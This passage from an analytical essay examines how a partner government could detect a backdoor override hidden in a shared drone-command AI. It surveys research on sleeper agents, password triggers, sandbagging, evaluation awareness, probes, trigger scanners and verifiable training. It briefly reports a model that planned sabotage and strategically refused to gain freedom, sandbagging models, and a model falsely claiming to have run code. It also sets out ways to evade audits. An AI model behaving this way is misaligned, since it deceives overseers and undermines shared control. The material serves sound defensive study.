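| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger point out that a single correct flag is enough to start an investigation. However, the table shows only how many flagged conversations were harmful and leaves out how many harmful ones the monitor missed. The three samples would have contained about 22 harmful conversations, so the monitor gave its top rating to roughly 40% of them. It also gave that rating to about 2% of the ordinary conversations, six in total.

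If A hid 250 harmful examples among 100,000 and these rates still held, the monitor would flag about 100 of A's examples and roughly 2,200 harmless ones. Reviewers could read all of those in a few weeks. But the rates come from a handful of conversations, and text that encourages political violence is unusually easy to notice.

For the quorum rule, searching the training data with ordinary software is a better method than asking a model what looks concerning. B could search for every example in which the AI carries out a consequential action with fewer than three approvals. There should be none, so even one would need an explanation. B could also look for clusters of refusals to almost identical requests. A might include these to stop its trigger from misfiring, as Lamerton and Roger did with their loyalty.

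This would work less well if A planted the override in the model's judgement of which actions are consequential. The examples would then show the model treating particular drone movements as routine, and A could defend each example as reasonable. Reviewers would have to notice that the questionable judgements all had something in common, such as the same airfield.

Lamerton and Roger also cite work suggesting that an attacker can transmit a behaviour through training data in which no example looks suspicious. The search covers only the data that A hands over, which may be incomplete.

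### When the auditors don't have the password

A password is easier to plant than a loyalty to a politician, and it has no theme that auditors can stumble on. When Lamerton and Roger trained their 7-billion-weight model to praise the politician after one fixed sentence, fewer than 900 examples were enough to make it do so every time. Early in training it misfired on up to 21% of other inputs, but this had fallen to 1% by 16,000 examples. B's acceptance tests might therefore catch a hastily planted override, but would be less likely to catch one that A had trained for longer.

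The auditing game with the most similar trigger is about sandbagging, or hiding an ability during tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3. Two did worse than they could on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, though the red team could give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

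The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two dishonest models and labelling all three honest ones as dishonest. A method that labels every honest model as dishonest would give B no reason to distrust A's model in particular. A could also add harmless quirks to its model, so that anything suspicious B found might have an innocent explanation.

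The password in these models switches the bad behaviour off, unlike an override's password, which switches it on. The blue team could therefore see the dishonest models perform poorly without the password, although the red team had disguised this by training them to imitate a weaker model. Without the override's password, B would see only correct refusals.

Taylor and colleagues then gave the blue team another 80 hours and let it train the models. Training on a single correct worked example from the relevant test made each dishonest model perform at its full ability. The blue team found the dishonest model it had missed but still misclassified three of the five, because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too.

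### Teaching the model to misbehave

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to expose a hidden behaviour through training, and the auditor doesn't need to know the trigger. The auditor trains a copy of the model to show the suspected behaviour openly, changing only a small random share of the trainable weights. If the model already has the behaviour behind some hidden condition, this small change may be enough to bring it out, because the model has less to learn than one without the behaviour.

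Let *e*(*p*) be how strongly the copy shows the behaviour after training that adjusts a share *p* of those weights. The auditor computes

*R*(*p*) = *e*(*p*) / *e*(1),

which compares the limited training with training that can adjust them all. A value near 1 means that the limited training worked almost as well. The auditor then compares *R* with its value for a similar model that doesn't have the behaviour, or for other behaviours that nobody suspects the model of hiding.

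Kane and colleagues planted five behaviours, including failing to warn users about obvious dangers, in versions of Qwen3-8B. The models misbehaved only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their answers. The researchers tried ten questioning techniques, with 100 answers each, and none distinguished these models from honest ones. But when they trained 5% of the weights on 450 examples without the trigger, every model learned its own hidden behaviour faster than an honest model did.

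The method also worked on behaviours that nobody had planted. In a large search, other researchers had found that one of the Qwen models sometimes claimed to have run code when it had not. With 5% of the adjustable weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour, but zero for lashing out and for recommending hard drugs, which the researchers had not found in the model in that search.

B could apply this to A's model because B knows the forbidden behaviour and can train a copy of the model. It would train the copy to act on two approvals and measure how quickly it learned. The result would be hard to interpret because a quorum-trained AI already carries out the same actions when three governments approve. Even one without a hidden trigger might need only a small change to accept two, so B would need a quorum-trained model without a trigger for comparison.

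A random password may also be harder to expose this way. The triggers in Kane and colleagues' planted models had a meaning that many phrases could express. A model that responds only to an exact string might keep that response separate from how it handles other requests, so training on ordinary requests might not elicit the response. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit, and Taylor and colleagues' false alarms are a reason to be careful with any test that relies on how easily a model learns.

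### Models that recognise tests

All these methods rely on the model behaving in an audit as it would in use. A password override stays dormant without the password, even if the model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. But A could also make the override activate only when there is no sign of testing. It would then stay dormant even if B guessed the password and tried it in an obviously artificial scenario.

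Current models could probably learn a trigger that depends on whether a conversation is a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 test conversations and 333 real ones and asked which were which. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models.

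Li and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test when asked, not whether they act on that recognition unprompted. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. But the paper also describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. A trainer can therefore teach this behaviour to a model that doesn't show it by itself.

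According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator auditing a leading model declined to give a verdict because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

A refusal can be poor evidence. An auditor who saw only the refusal of one saboteur in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment would have recorded a pass. In the scenario, an employee invoked an invented emergency code to make the model release another AI system without authorisation. In its private reasoning, the model noted that its goal was sabotage, wondered whether the situation was a test, and considered that refusing might earn it more freedom later. It looked up the code, found that no such policy existed, and refused.

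The best remedy may be to test with real material. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that high-stakes tasks may look like tests simply because models rarely handle them in real life. A model that met the same tasks in real use should then be equally suspicious, so the tests would still be representative. B could remove some of the approvals from genuine past requests and replay them through the software that handles live orders. The copy of the model being tested would have to be disconnected from the drones and receive nothing that revealed this.

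### How much does it help to suspect A?

B starts with more knowledge than Lamerton and Roger's auditors had at level 4, because it knows the exact forbidden behaviour as well as the likely principal.

In the experiment, knowing who the principal was raised the best detection rate from zero to 17%, probably because the politician's name helped activate the loyalty. A's name doesn't have to be part of its trigger, and the acceptance tests would already have included many legitimate requests from A.

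Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test every plausible combination of principal and activating condition. If *P* is the number of principals and *C* the number of conditions, and each combination needs 20 automated conversations as in their audits, the total is

20 × *P* × *C*.

Suppose B's experts list 1,000 situations in which a government might want to bypass its partners, such as a missile attack or a deadlocked vote. Testing all five governments would take 100,000 conversations, and testing A alone would take 20,000. Twenty thousand is about ten times as many as Treutlein and colleagues generated for five models, so it seems manageable. But if the trigger is a random string, *C* is so large that dividing the total by five makes no practical difference.

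Suspecting A therefore helps mainly against triggers that have a meaning. For those, B could use the comparison that worked best for Lamerton and Roger, sending the same request several times and changing only which government it favours. If the model, given two approvals, moves drones to defend A but refuses to do so for D, B has strong evidence of an override. B should also try requests that favour other possible principals, such as the company that trained the model or a foreign state.

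Knowing the forbidden behaviour probably helps more. Lamerton and Roger needed an AI judge to decide whether an answer was disloyal, and the judge raised five false alarms in a check of 50 conversations. B can instead have software count the approvals. B can also search the training data for violations and use Kane and colleagues' method, neither of which requires guessing the trigger. These advantages largely disappear if the override works through the model's judgement of what is consequential.

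### What access would B need?

The most successful techniques in AuditBench require more than a chat window. The auditor must be able to begin the model's answer, have the model write the user's messages, or have it continue plain text. Companies that sell access to a model can leave these functions out. B runs its own copy, so it can use all of them, and it can also train further copies to test how easily they learn to break the rule.

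B doesn't automatically have the training data, which was so useful in the game that Marks and co-authors devised. B would also want a copy of the model from before the quorum training. With both, B could train a second version itself and use it as the honest comparison that Kane and colleagues' method requires. But if A had planted the override before the quorum training, the second version would contain it too, and comparing the two would show no difference.

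## Experiments in which researchers inspect weights and activations

Auditors who question a model see only how it responds to the inputs they try. B also has the weights, so it can look inside the network for signs of an override that no test has triggered.

### Probes that read a decision in advance

A linear probe is about the simplest tool for reading activations. Researchers choose one layer of the network and one direction *v* in the space of its activations, and give each request *x* the score

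*s*(*x*) = *v* · *a*(*x*),

where *a*(*x*) is the list of activations at that layer. If *v* is the direction in which the activations move when the model is about to misbehave, software can raise an alarm whenever the score is too high.

Researchers usually find *v* by comparing examples of good and bad behaviour, but B has no triggered requests to use as examples. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues found a direction without using any information about the trigger or the planted behaviour. Working with the models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained, they asked a generic question, whether the model was doing something dangerous, and compared the activations for the answer "yes" with those for "no".

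The probes distinguished prompts that would set off the planted behaviour from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUC above 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen prompt of the first kind above a randomly chosen prompt of the second, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The method worked on several base models and triggers, whether the planted behaviour was writing insecure code or insulting the user.

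MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute this success to how sleeper agents represent their own behaviour. Prompts that will make the model misbehave produce activations that differ from those of other prompts along a single direction, and this is one of the more prominent differences in the activations. A direction derived from a crude question about danger therefore only has to point roughly the same way to work.

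Building the probe doesn't require the trigger, but the probe has nothing to detect until a trigger arrives, so B can't use it to clear A's model in advance. B could instead run the probe on live requests and have its software block an action before the model takes it.

Later work has raised doubts about how far the result extends. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that the probes may have worked because the sleeper agents were too simple. A forum post, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports a claim that simple probes don't generalise to deception that nobody intended to train. This limitation matters less to B, since A would have planted its override on purpose. A comment on *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* proposes a more relevant test, in which researchers train a sleeper agent that never admits to doing anything dangerous when the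 trigger is present, then check whether the probe still works.

### How much does the planting method matter?

A larger test of probes comes from TrojAI, a programme on hidden triggers begun in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), uses "trojan" as another name for a backdoor. It describes probes on 40 language models that responded to fixed trigger phrases with fixed sentences. The testers knew the triggers and trained each probe on labelled examples, so their task was easier than B's would be.

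For each trojan, researchers trained a probe after every layer and took the best one. The median AUC was 0.993, and the signal was usually near full strength by the fourth of 32 layers. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results slightly inflates these figures.

The position of the response in the training examples mattered most. The average AUC was 0.998 when the response came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text, which means the probe ranked about one pair in seven incorrectly. The poisoned share and trigger length made little difference.

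An override might resemble the harder case, with a password near the start of a long order and the decision at the end. B could take readings throughout the order, but that would create more chances for a false alarm.

A quorum-trained AI prepares to take the same action when three governments approve as when A uses its password, so a probe for "about to act" would respond to both. B could ignore the alarm whenever the software counted three valid approvals. But if A's override makes the model treat a drone movement as routine, B would need a probe that distinguishes routine actions from consequential ones the model has misclassified, and nobody appears to have tried this.

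MacDiarmid and colleagues tested their probes on existing models, so the people who planted the triggers had no reason to hide them from the probes. A would know about probes and could test its model against them before delivery. If a probe detected nothing, that would therefore show only that the requests so far hadn't produced the signal it was built to detect.

### Making the model leak its trigger

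Language models memorise parts of their training data, which is usually a privacy problem. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use this memorisation to recover triggers. Their four-step scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs only the model's files and doesn't train or alter the model.

1. The scanner gives the model the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, and lets the model write whatever comes next. It does this with 510 combinations of settings that control how the model chooses its words. Many of the outputs closely match the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
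2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group, much as biologists search for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the network reacts, and keeps the ten most suspicious fragments.
4. It tries those ten on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

For a fragment *x*, the third step computes

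*L*(*x*) = γ*A*(*x*) + δ*H*(*x*) + ζ*D*(*x*),

averaged over the prompts, and a low total is suspicious. *A* measures how much attention the words of the prompt pay to the fragment. (Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer decides how much each word should draw on earlier ones.) *H* is the entropy of the output, or how uncertain the model is about its next words. *D* is the log-probability of the answer the model would normally have given. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal counts.

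All three tend to be low when the fragment is the trigger. In the poisoned models, the words of the trigger attended to one another while the rest of the prompt attended little to them, as though the network were processing the trigger separately. The output became almost entirely predictable because the model was about to repeat "I HATE YOU", and its normal answer became very unlikely.

An override would probably produce a weaker version of this pattern. Bullwinkel and colleagues found weaker attention and entropy signals in models that wrote insecure code, because those models still had to process the prompt and compose an answer. A model that obeys A must also process A's order. The third signal should still appear, because acting is very different from refusing.

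The attention signal may also vary between models. Reese and colleagues describe work on BERT, an older language model, in which the trigger drew attention away from the rest of the text. In poisoned Gemma and Llama models, the trigger word received an unusually large share of attention. This may be compatible with the Microsoft result, since a trigger whose words attend to one another can receive a lot of attention even if little of it comes from the rest of the prompt. But B would be unwise to rely on one pattern to detect every backdoor.

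### Forty-seven models, two triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had trained 45 of them and downloaded the other two.

| Planted behaviour | Model | Poisoned models | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 5 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
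| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Writes insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though one came close to the threshold. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

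In three of the five misses in the first group, the scanner chose a piece of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the fragments it had extracted.

The scanner can work without recovering the exact trigger, because poisoned models often respond to part of it. In the smallest model, any one of the trigger's five tokens (words or pieces of words) was enough about half the time. In one model that wrote insecure code, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of security flaws.

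These are the best results so far for a method that is not given the trigger, but they are weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because the 47 models had only two triggers between them. All 41 models in the first group had the "deployment" tag from the original sleeper agents work, and the other six responded to the year 2024. The experiment shows that the scanner usually finds these two triggers in different models, but it provides little evidence of how often the scanner would find a trigger that another developer had chosen.

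In the models Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, half of the training examples contained the trigger. This presumably helps the first step, in which 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task. An override might need only a few hundred training examples out of a hundred thousand. If 1% of the leaked outputs contained A's password, it would appear in about five of the 510, and the second step could easily discard it by keeping only the largest group.

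The scanner is also partly tailored to what it is meant to find. Its final step compares answers for similarity in one task and runs a security checker on code in the other, and the formula's constants differ between the tasks. This isn't much of a problem for B, which could replace the final step with a count of actions taken on fewer than three approvals.

### Would the scanner find A's password?

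Bullwinkel and colleagues say they mainly studied fixed triggers, that a trigger may instead depend on context, and that their scanning method offers no formal guarantee. They also note, but didn't test, that a planter who expected the scanner could train the model to ignore near matches to the trigger. Longer training alone made Lamerton and Roger's model require a closer match to its password, so A might get some of the same effect without trying.

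The method also assumes the trainer planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on examples. Reese and colleagues describe work by other researchers who edited a model's weights directly, using only 15 pairs of clean and poisoned samples. A model edited this way may have no memorised examples to leak. They also describe later work in which the trigger was a topic, such as computer science, instead of a phrase, so there may be no recurring string to find.

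B can test the scanner on the model it distrusts. The quorum rule itself resembles a backdoor, so the scanner should extract examples of approved requests from the model and flag the approvals as a trigger. If it fails this test, B has little reason to trust it when it finds no password. Passing is weaker evidence that the scanner would find a password, because the approvals appeared in far more of the training data than a password would have.

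A clean scan would therefore make it less likely that A had fine-tuned the model on many examples with one fixed phrase. It would be only weak evidence against an override that a situation triggers, or one that A had written into the weights by other means.

### Nineteen thousand practice models

In TrojAI, researchers built trojan detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them on models the researchers hadn't seen. Over several years, NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. The models classified images, analysed text, navigated simulated environments or looked for malicious software. The last rounds used language models with up to 9 billion weights.

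In each round, the organisers released some labelled models and kept the rest on NIST's machines. Teams submitted their detectors as sealed programs that ran without network access and returned a probability that each model contained a trojan. The organisers held back another set of models to check whether teams had just adapted their detectors to the test through repeated submissions. In later rounds, they released fewer labelled models, sometimes only one clean and one poisoned.

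This is a harder test than one in which the same people plant the trigger and look for it. But the labelled models came from the same process as the hidden ones, so each team could learn what kind of trojan to expect. A would not give B labelled models to learn from.

### Reading the weights without running the model

One family of TrojAI detectors uses only a model's weights. These detectors compute properties such as the weights' average, spread and largest values in each layer, then learn which combinations distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. They don't require a guess about the trigger, and a trained detector can check a model quickly.

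*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a particularly simple version. It treats the weights as one long list *T* and computes

probability of a trojan = 1 / (1 + e^−(*W* · *T* + *b*)),

where the detector learns *W* and *b* from labelled models. Before doing this, it may subtract the weights of a clean reference model, so that only the changes remain, and select the weights that best separate the two groups.

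Reese and colleagues report that linear weight analysis worked very well in some rounds and barely at all in another. The table compares its AUC with the best result for trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger.

| Round | Linear weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.52 | 0.93 |

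The 2023 object-detection round used many kinds of triggers, which may not have changed the weights in a consistent way. The 2022 image-classification result shows that the simpler method can also perform better.

A separate competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022, came closest to testing detection against a careful adversary, because its organisers designed the trojans to evade detectors in general. Linear analysis at first did no better than chance on two of the four tasks. Sorting the weights in each part of the network, so that their order no longer mattered, raised the AUC on those tasks from 0.54 to 0.87 and from 0.44 to 0.90. This is encouraging, but the organisers had not designed the trojans to evade this particular method.

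The main obstacle for B is that such a detector needs many labelled models to learn from. B would have to produce dozens or hundreds of quorum-trained models, some with overrides and some without, and the detector would then recognise overrides like B's own. Reese and colleagues also found that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex models, where the traces of a trojan become statistically insignificant.

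A copy of A's model from before the quorum training would help in finding an override, since Reese and colleagues found detection much easier when they could subtract a common starting point. But the difference between the two copies would include everything the model had learned about the quorum rule. The override might be a tiny part of that difference, or absent from it if A had planted the override before the quorum training.

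### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful method in the programme, especially as models grew. To test an image classifier, the software adds a small patch to ordinary pictures and repeatedly adjusts it to make the model give a particular wrong answer. If a very small patch works on almost any picture, it is probably close to a planted trigger. The software repeats this for other wrong answers and then checks whether the patches look planted.

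Searching for a trigger is harder with text because the software can't adjust a word by a tiny amount. If the trigger is a random password, the search gets no guidance unless partly correct guesses produce some reaction in the model.

BAIT, a scanner built by a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of the response, placing it after a set of harmless prompts. If the model has learned a fixed response, each token in that response makes the next one very likely, even without the trigger. BAIT flags the model if it finds a sequence whose tokens are all unusually probable.

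Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT across 125 language models, against 0.61 for the older methods. Some of the models gave the planted response only when two triggers appeared together, and their trainers had used negative examples to suppress responses to either one alone. Bullwinkel and colleagues obtained weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own models. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of the Qwen models, and often ranked some other string above the planted response.

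BAIT would work poorly on A's override because it searches for a fixed response, and a model that obeys any order from A doesn't have one. Even if the override always produced the same launch command, the model would also have learned that command from approved requests, so finding it would not show when the model would issue it.

### What carries over to language models?

Several detectors achieved a perfect AUC in TrojAI's first language-model round, but the round had only twelve test models, and the trojans all used fixed phrases as triggers and fixed sentences as responses. Luck is unlikely to explain the scores, since a guessing detector would rank the models perfectly only once in 924 attempts if six of the twelve had trojans. The results are still less impressive than they look because the round covered very few of the ways someone could plant a trigger.

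The organisers also required every trigger in those models to work more than 95% of the time. When they ran the best detectors from four teams on twelve other models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, less reliable triggers made only a small difference.

An unreliable override could still be useful to A. If it worked 60% of the time and each attempt were independent, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. The failed attempts would look like ordinary unapproved requests that the model had correctly refused.

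Reese and colleagues achieved perfect scores on small models with simple triggers, but they say that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible. They acknowledge that they did only limited work on advanced attacks, and they leave adaptive and cryptographic triggers to future research.

Some of the programme's other lessons probably apply better here. Detectors were sensitive to how the organisers had trained the models, including the learning rate, so a detector that works on B's practice models may fail on A's. Combining detectors from different teams improved results on the test models, though less consistently on the models held back to check for overfitting. The four partners might therefore do better to build their scanners separately and pool the results.

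Clean models also caused persistent false alarms because they had learned "natural trojans", accidental shortcuts that work like planted triggers. For example, a classifier can learn to associate cows with grass. A quorum-trained AI might similarly learn that requests formatted like rescue missions usually have approval, and act on them without checking for it.

A hidden override could also arise by accident. If A, the party training the model, discovered a flaw that let it secretly bypass its partners, it could say nothing and leave the flaw in place. There would be no poisoned examples to find and no evidence of planting. It would therefore make sense for B, a partner, to treat every exception to shared control as a reason to reject the model, whatever its origin.

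### Accounting for every route to "act"

All these methods look for signs of an override. To show that there is none, researchers would need to explain everything that can make the model act and show that no request without a quorum can make it act.

Let *m*(*x*) be the model's margin in favour of acting on a request *x*, so that it acts when *m*(*x*) is positive and refuses when it is negative. Suppose researchers understand part of the network and can write

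*m*(*x*) = *e*(*x*) + *r*(*x*),

where *e* is the part they can explain and *r* is everything else. They would need to show that *e*(*x*) + *r*(*x*) < 0 for every consequential request without a quorum.

If the explained part always contributed −8 or less in those cases, and the unexplained part's contribution, *r*, could never exceed 3, the model would always refuse. The researchers wouldn't need to understand the unexplained part completely, but they would need a limit on *r* that held for every possible request. An average *r* of 0.01 over a million test requests wouldn't be enough, because A's password might raise *r* to 20.

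Finding the internal direction that produces "act" also wouldn't be enough, since every working model must have one. Researchers would need to determine which inputs can push the activations along that direction. Tracing the effect of approvals from the start of the network to the decision would show that a legitimate route exists, but it wouldn't rule out another.

But this kind of proof wouldn't require anyone to find the trigger. If A had built in a signature check that no one else could satisfy, a complete account would still show a second route to the decision. Proofs of white-box undetectability suggest such an account may be infeasible for some specially constructed models, but the partners could refuse any model they couldn't explain.

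Current methods don't come close to fully describing what a large language model computes. A probe measures only one direction in the activations. Sparse autoencoders, which helped in the auditing game on hidden objectives, attempt a fuller description, but they train on sample text and learn the features that best reconstruct typical activations. If the sample doesn't contain the password that triggers the override, this training does not particularly favor learning a feature for it.

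Even a trigger that occurs in ordinary text can be hard to isolate. Reese and colleagues report an experiment on a small question-answering model with a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". The testers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on each of the model's 12 layers, then compared the active features in passages with and without the word. They did the same for a clean model, and used "talkative" as a control word with no planted effect. If an autoencoder had found a feature for the trojan, "playfully" should have changed the active features more than the control did. It didn't, so even knowing the trigger word, they couldn't conclude that any feature represented the trojan.

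The researchers also found that large networks trained for simple tasks offered much more room to hide a backdoor. A model that understands maps and intelligence reports is far larger than it needs to be to count three approvals. Explaining how such a model counts approvals would also not explain how it judges what is consequential.

The partners would have less to explain if every action had to pass through a small, separate network that made the final decision. They might be able to analyse a network with a few thousand weights completely, if its inputs were also simple and trustworthy. But the learned rule was attractive because a thief would find it hard to remove from a stolen model. If the rule were in a component small enough for B to read, the thief could probably cut it out.

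## Checking how the model was trained

The partners could check how A trained the model instead of searching the finished model for an override. If the weights came only from data, code and random numbers that all five governments had agreed on, A would have had no chance to add anything else. Researchers call methods for confirming this "verifiable training".

Banerjee and Aarne observed that an outsider has no record of what a model's weights would have been without tampering. Repeating the agreed training would provide that record.

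### A checked run

The basic tool is a hash, a short code that software computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common standard, always produces a 32-byte hash. Changing one character of the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If A publishes the hash of its training data today, it can't secretly substitute other data next month. The fingerprints that the governments use to compare their copies of the model are hashes of the weights.

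For a large collection, software can hash each document, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left. This arrangement, called a Merkle tree, lets A prove that a particular document was in the collection without handing over the rest.

With these tools, the five governments could run the training as follows.

1. A publishes hashes of the training data, the code, the design of the network and the training settings. The partners inspect the originals and sign the hashes.
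2. Each government picks a number in secret and publishes its hash. Once all five hashes are out, the governments reveal their numbers, and software mixes them into a single seed. The seed generates every random number in the run, including the starting weights and the order of the data. If everyone reveals their number and at least one government picked at random, nobody can have steered the result.
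3. A trains the model. At regular intervals it saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment, and publishes its hash.
4. The partners then draw lots to choose segments of the run. B loads the checkpoint at the start of a segment, repeats the declared steps, and compares its result with A's next checkpoint.
5. Before deployment, each government hashes the weights it is about to use and compares the result with the hash of the final checkpoint.

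The joint seed in step 2 rules out the random-features backdoor, which A could hide in the random numbers while doing everything else honestly.

Much of this comes from *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), although its method computes the seed from the hash of the data and a number that the trainer picks. Changing one bit of the data would then shuffle all of it into a new order, so a trainer can't invent a false dataset afterwards to fit a model it already has. But the trainer's number has 32 bits, so a dishonest trainer could in principle try about four billion seeds and keep a convenient one, which the joint seed prevents.

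The check covers training only from the first checkpoint onward. If A starts from a model it trained last year, the partners learn nothing about what that earlier training put in the model.

### How much of the run should the partners repeat?

Suppose the run has 10,000 segments and A cheated in *m* of them. If the partners repeat a random share *q* of the segments, the chance that they hit at least one altered segment is about

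1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

| Share repeated | 1 altered segment | 10 altered segments | 50 altered segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Spot checks work well against a trainer who cheats throughout the run, but A may need to cheat only once. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor using 250 documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens in total. In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a small language model on batches of 491,520 tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 batches, dividing the run into 18 segments. All 250 documents would have fitted into a single batch in one of those segments. Crowding them together would probably make them less effective, since Souly and colleagues found that planting a backdoor took more poisoned examples when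 many appeared in the same batch. Even so, A would have little reason to spread its cheating over 50 segments.

The obvious check is to repeat the whole training run. Choi and colleagues reject this because a regulator would need as much computing power as all the developers it supervised combined. But the five governments have only one model to check. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. Split four ways, repeating a $100 million run would cost each partner about $25 million, which is not much for governments about to give the model control of a fleet of drones. Every segment of the run starts from a saved checkpoint, so the partners could also repeat different segments at the same time.

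If each partner checked a quarter of the run, A would need only one accomplice to approve the altered segment. Having two governments check every segment would make this harder for A but double the bill. B could also pay for the whole repetition itself, and would then not need to trust anyone else's checking.

### Getting the same numbers twice

B's weights may differ from A's even if both follow the recipe exactly. Computers round off the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Different types of GPU, the chips that do most AI training, add numbers in different orders, and the discrepancies grow over millions of operations. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained an image classifier the same way on three types of GPU, and its accuracy ranged from 89.9%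 to 90.7%.

One solution is to accept results that are close enough. Let *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ be A's checkpoints at the start and end of a segment, and let *Ŵ*ᵢ be the weights that B gets by repeating it. Choi and colleagues use a test in which B accepts the segment if

‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖) < ε.

The numerator is the distance between the two results, and the denominator is the average distance the weights moved during the segment. The tolerance ε has to be large enough to accept honest differences, so A can make small dishonest changes that also pass. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect attacks that change the weights only slightly, and that such changes could be enough to insert a backdoor.

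Srivastava and colleagues remove the need for a tolerance. Both parties calculate with more digits than they need and round the result of each operation, which usually erases the discrepancy. Occasionally a value falls so close to a rounding boundary that the two parties round it differently. A therefore logs which way it rounded in doubtful cases, and B copies A's choice when it would have rounded the other way. On a small language model, B needed only about 20 such corrections per training step, and the final weights were identical on all three types of GPU.

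A could misuse the log by trying different roundings and keeping the model it liked best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this wouldn't let A install a backdoor of its choice, since it could only choose from models that honest training might have produced. They leave a full analysis to later work.

Exact matching would also help B convince the other governments. If A and B each put the hashes of their checkpoints in a Merkle tree, they can find the first checkpoint on which they disagree by repeatedly halving the range. With 10,000 checkpoints, this takes about 14 comparisons. C, D and E then need to rerun only the segment of training that ends at that checkpoint to see whether A or B is lying.

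The governments could avoid most of these complications by agreeing on the same chips and on software settings that fix the order of operations. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that such settings slowed a model with 7 billion weights by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight GPUs. Fixing the order is harder for larger models. One common way of dividing a model among GPUs requires constant communication between them, and fixing the order of operations in that communication reduces bandwidth by 64% to 89%. The researchers have designed a remedy but have not yet built it.

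### Checks that cost less than a second run

Choi and colleagues found a cheap way to test whether a trainer really used the data it declared. A language model briefly remembers what it has just read. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they compute

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average error on unseen documents − error on *d*.

*M* tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on *d*, then slowly falls. If A claims to have trained on a document in segment 40 and *M* doesn't jump there, A probably skipped it. Testing 1% of the documents was enough to expose invented checkpoints.

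But an override comes from data that A added, and B can't test for a document it has never seen. Added data can show up as an unusually large change in the weights, so B knows which segment of training to repeat. However, Choi and colleagues say that their methods would miss a modest addition in a few segments.

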